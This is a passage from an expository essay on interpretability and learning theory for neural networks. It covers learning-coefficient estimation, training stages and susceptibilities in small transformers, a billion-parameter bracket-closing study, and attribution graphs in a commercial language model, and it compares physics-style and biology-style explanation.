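where λ is the learning coefficient. The two terms correspond to the two lengths in Queloz and Beckmann's criterion for compression. The first is what remains to be recorded once one has the model, and the second is the cost of specifying the model. In an ordinary statistical model, n examples determine each weight to a precision of about 1/√n, so each weight costs ½ log n and λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are singular, which means that one can often change the weights without changing what the network computes. This makes λ smaller.

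Two weights, each between −1 and 1, are enough to show the effect. With the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is below a small threshold ε form a disc of area πε. When ε is one millionth, the disc covers less than a millionth of the available square. With the loss w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the settings below the same threshold form a cross that covers about 0.8% of the square. Apart from a constant factor, this second loss is that of the two-weight linear network when its correct output is always zero.

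*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ by the rate at which this area shrinks. The disc's area shrinks in proportion to ε, so its λ is 1. The cross's area shrinks in proportion to √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its λ is 1/2. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so λ log n is 13.8 for the disc and 6.9 for the cross, a difference of about 7. The next term in Watanabe's formula depends on log log n and raises the difference to 9.5. Computing both integrals directly, with all settings equally plausible beforehand, gives 9.1. If both minima fit the data equally well, the region around the cross is therefore about 9,000 times as probable as the region around the disc.

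The two terms of the free energy can also favor different solutions. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 50 higher. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 50 log n, which holds up to about 54,500 examples. Beyond that, nearly all the probability moves to the complicated solution. The binary perceptron jumps to its teacher's weights through a similar competition between fit and the number of available settings.

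### Estimating the learning coefficient

For a transformer, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. They introduce an inverse temperature β and draw settings with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where the second term keeps the sampler close to the trained weights w*. For a gas, the derivative of log Z gives the average energy. The same step applied to Watanabe's formula shows that the average loss of the sampled networks exceeds the trained network's loss by about λ/(nβ), so

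λ ≈ nβ (average sampled loss − trained loss).

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 in the loss then gives λ ≈ 72. They tested the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known, and found it accurate. When they trained an image-recognition network in several ways, higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples gave a lower λ and better accuracy on new images. This held even where the training loss had fallen to zero in most runs, so the estimate could distinguish networks with the same training loss.

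### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the curve and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. They then found that the model first learned which token tends to follow which, and next learned common phrases of several tokens. In the third and fourth stages it formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has already appeared and "Prior" comes up again, this circuit predicts "Art". It consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the first layer record which token came before each position, and some in the second layer use this record to find the earlier occurrence.

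Runs that started from different random weights went through similar stages. In a second model, trained on a regression task, Hoogland and colleagues found that measures of the loss's curvature did not reveal the stage boundaries that λ did. Most, but not all, of the stages coincided with a recognisable change in the model. The names of the stages came from other measurements, since the λ curve alone shows that something changed but not what.

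The theory also describes a different process from training. Watanabe's formula describes how a probability distribution over all weight settings shifts as examples accumulate, whereas gradient descent moves a single setting step by step. Hoogland and colleagues write that the general connection between the two remains to be understood. They cite a study of small networks in which both processes made sudden transitions that showed up in λ. Huang and Deng caution that ordinary training need not lead to a Boltzmann distribution at any temperature, because its noise depends on the weights and the data and is stronger in some directions than in others.

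This objection weakens the explanation of the stages more than it weakens λ as a measurement. λ describes the shape of the loss around a trained network, which doesn't depend on the path training took to get there. But explaining why the induction circuit forms after the network learns common phrases requires showing that gradient descent trades off loss against λ in the same way as the Bayesian calculation, and so far the evidence for that comes from very small networks.

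### Susceptibilities

An experimenter can learn about a magnet by changing the field a little and measuring the response, which physicists call the susceptibility. For independent magnets, the experimenter doesn't need to change the field, because the spontaneous fluctuations of the magnetisation already determine the response. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. The change in the field becomes a small change in the training data, such as a little more legal text, and the response is the resulting change in a chosen component of the network.

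Take one attention head. Let R be the rise in the average loss L when the sampler moves only that head's weights, and let ℓ be the loss on one particular token in its context. The head's susceptibility to seeing that token more often is

χ = −covariance of R and (ℓ − L),

computed over the sampled weights. After subtracting the head's average, a negative value means that changes which damage the head also make this token less probable. The head then normally supports the prediction. A positive value means that it works against it.

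Baker and colleagues computed these values for the 16 heads of the same kind of 3-million-weight model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next strongest separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the others. The same separation appeared in four models trained from different starting weights. An earlier study had identified these heads, so the result was a good check on the method. However, the pattern that separates the circuit accounts for less than 2% of the variation, and someone who did not know what to look for might have missed it.

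Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, then studied Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights from an openly available family. They computed the responses to 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar responses. They found 510 groups that people could interpret, including words that open a sentence, exponents in mathematical expressions, and commas in lists of email addresses. According to the theory, the model should respond similarly to tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons. But similar responses need not imply similar reasons, because a model that has not learned to distinguish two kinds of token will also respond to them alike.

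Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Half of the groups matched a feature. Because the two methods are so different, this agreement is evidence that both detect something real, but the other half of the groups lack this support. The groups also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Patterning* (2026) proposes using susceptibilities in reverse, to calculate which change in the data would produce a desired change in a model's internal structure.

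### What the sampler measures

All these estimates depend on the sampler's step size, its temperature and the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. Baker and colleagues call the effect of such settings on susceptibilities "poorly understood". *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) varied the settings to look for a range in which the estimate no longer depended on the step size. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) relied mainly on judging by eye whether the sampled loss had levelled off. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that samplers which adapt their steps stay accurate over a wider range of step sizes, at least on linear networks with a known λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume around a trained network without the pull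 or long sampling runs.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the method on Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. They chose the task of closing nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ), because its correct algorithm is known. Without using λ, they first disabled parts of the network and observed the effect, and so identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the ones that perform the task. When they removed the directions of activity that record which brackets are open, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61% to 15%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

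Ji and colleagues then tested whether the shape of the loss identifies the same components. At the end of training, they ranked all 144 components by estimated λ and by the effect of disabling them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect of all components. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend across the whole model and is little evidence about any one component.

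Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the pull. They therefore restricted the sampled weights to a region where the predictions stay the same. In that region, curvature alone accounted for nearly all of the estimate, with a typical correction of 0.03%. The estimate kept growing as they lowered the temperature and did not settle at a single λ.

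These results cover one model and one artificial task, but they raise a serious problem. Gibbs's imagined copies of a gas are useful because nearly all of them have the same pressure. Sampled networks that make different predictions from the trained model are not copies of it in this sense, so averages over them may not describe it. The estimator can find λ in linear networks, where λ is known, but researchers do not yet know whether the number it gives for a large language model is λ, a measure of curvature, or an artifact of the settings.

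### A circuit in a commercial model

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the network's activity while it processes a text. Finding information in that activity does not show that the network uses it. Ji and colleagues could read the nesting depth of brackets from Pythia-1B's activity with a simple fitted formula before the model was trained, when it could not yet have been using this information. Researchers therefore prefer to change the activity and see whether the output changes as expected.

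In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models at the time. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore worked in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement for the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. It consists of 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once, and many of these respond to something that people can name.
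2. For a given prompt, they kept the attention heads' choices of where to look fixed, and added a correction for whatever the replacement got wrong.
3. They calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened later features and the final answer. They kept the strongest links and grouped similar features by hand, which gave a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. They tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

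One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as this account predicts. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines a two-step inference with a shortcut.

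This explanation is clear, and its prediction about a changed condition came true. However, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they presented successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only part of the computation. Because the method holds attention fixed, it does not explain why a head attended to one word and not another. The replacement model also makes errors, and it can reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Each graph describes only one prompt, so the Dallas graph does not show how the model finds the capital of France.

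### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Results like these have divided researchers over what to aim for. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists these as two of six orientations and developmental interpretability, the study of how models learn, as a third. Hoogland and colleagues' work on stages belongs to this third orientation.

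Neel Nanda, who helped to reverse-engineer a network that does modular addition, leads a team at Google DeepMind that announced a move towards a more pragmatic approach in 2025. Earlier that year, the team had found that simple probes, which are formulas fitted to a network's activity, detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. A pragmatic researcher can test such a detector against simpler methods and drop it if it does worse, without knowing why the better method works.

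The disagreement is about how much a partial explanation is worth. An ambitious researcher can object that a detector chosen for its accuracy may fail on a new kind of request, and that only someone who knew the mechanism could foresee the failure. Scaling laws have the same weakness when engineers extrapolate them. A pragmatic researcher can answer that an explanation covering a quarter of short prompts doesn't help anyone foresee failures on the rest either. The pragmatic answer seems right for present methods. But a detector that works for unknown reasons is an oracle in de Regt and Dieks's sense, so building a successful one would not by itself mean that anyone understands the model.

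Some researchers try to train networks that are easier to explain. In weight-sparse training, for example, they force most of the weights to zero so that each computation involves fewer connections. This can show that understandable networks are possible, but it does not explain networks already trained in the usual way.

### Physics and biology

Susceptibilities and attribution graphs have nearly opposite weaknesses. A susceptibility is an exactly defined number, but people have to interpret it, as they did when they named Gordon and colleagues' groups by reading the tokens in them. The features in an attribution graph represent concepts such as Texas and capital cities from the start, but each graph covers only one prompt, and people decide by inspection which features belong together.

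Simon and colleagues expect this division of labour. They call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and compare it to biology, while they compare their own learning mechanics to physics. They group singular learning theory with the physics because they think it has the same goal but uses different tools. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions in the network's activity, that each computation is located in a particular part of the network, that few features matter for any one input, and that complicated computations are built from simple ones. Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning could establish when these assumptions hold, and that interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, such as induction circuits.

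Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will explain why these mechanisms exist, as evolution does in biology. Network researchers have one advantage over biologists, because most of the history of life is lost, while a network can be saved at every stage of training and trained again with different data. Ji and colleagues used 154 saved versions of Pythia-1B. The correlations they found were weak, which shows that the two sides are still far from describing the same mechanism in the same terms.

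We should not demand a partition function from explanations in biology. A physician understands the heart as a pump with valves, and can work out what happens when a valve leaks without using an equation. People can grasp this account and use it to answer new questions, and experiments on the parts support it. The Dallas graph is the same kind of explanation. Of the five tests, only derivation has to be read differently here. A biologist meets it by showing through experiments that the parts produce the behaviour, and replacing Texas with California was such an experiment.

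But even by the standards of biology, an explanation should hold for more than one case. A physician can apply knowledge of one heart to the next patient because people inherit the same anatomy. Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, such as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. The evidence for language models is mixed but not discouraging, since the induction circuit appeared in all four of Baker and colleagues' models and the Pythia groups persisted across model sizes. For most circuits in commercial models, researchers don't yet know whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts or in other models.

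Biology can also be quantitative. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the electric currents through the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre, fitted equations to them, and calculated that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second. They had fitted the constants to the membrane currents without using data from the moving impulse, so the speed tested the mechanism. A comparable test for the Dallas circuit would be to use its features to predict which state capitals the model gets wrong before running the model on them.
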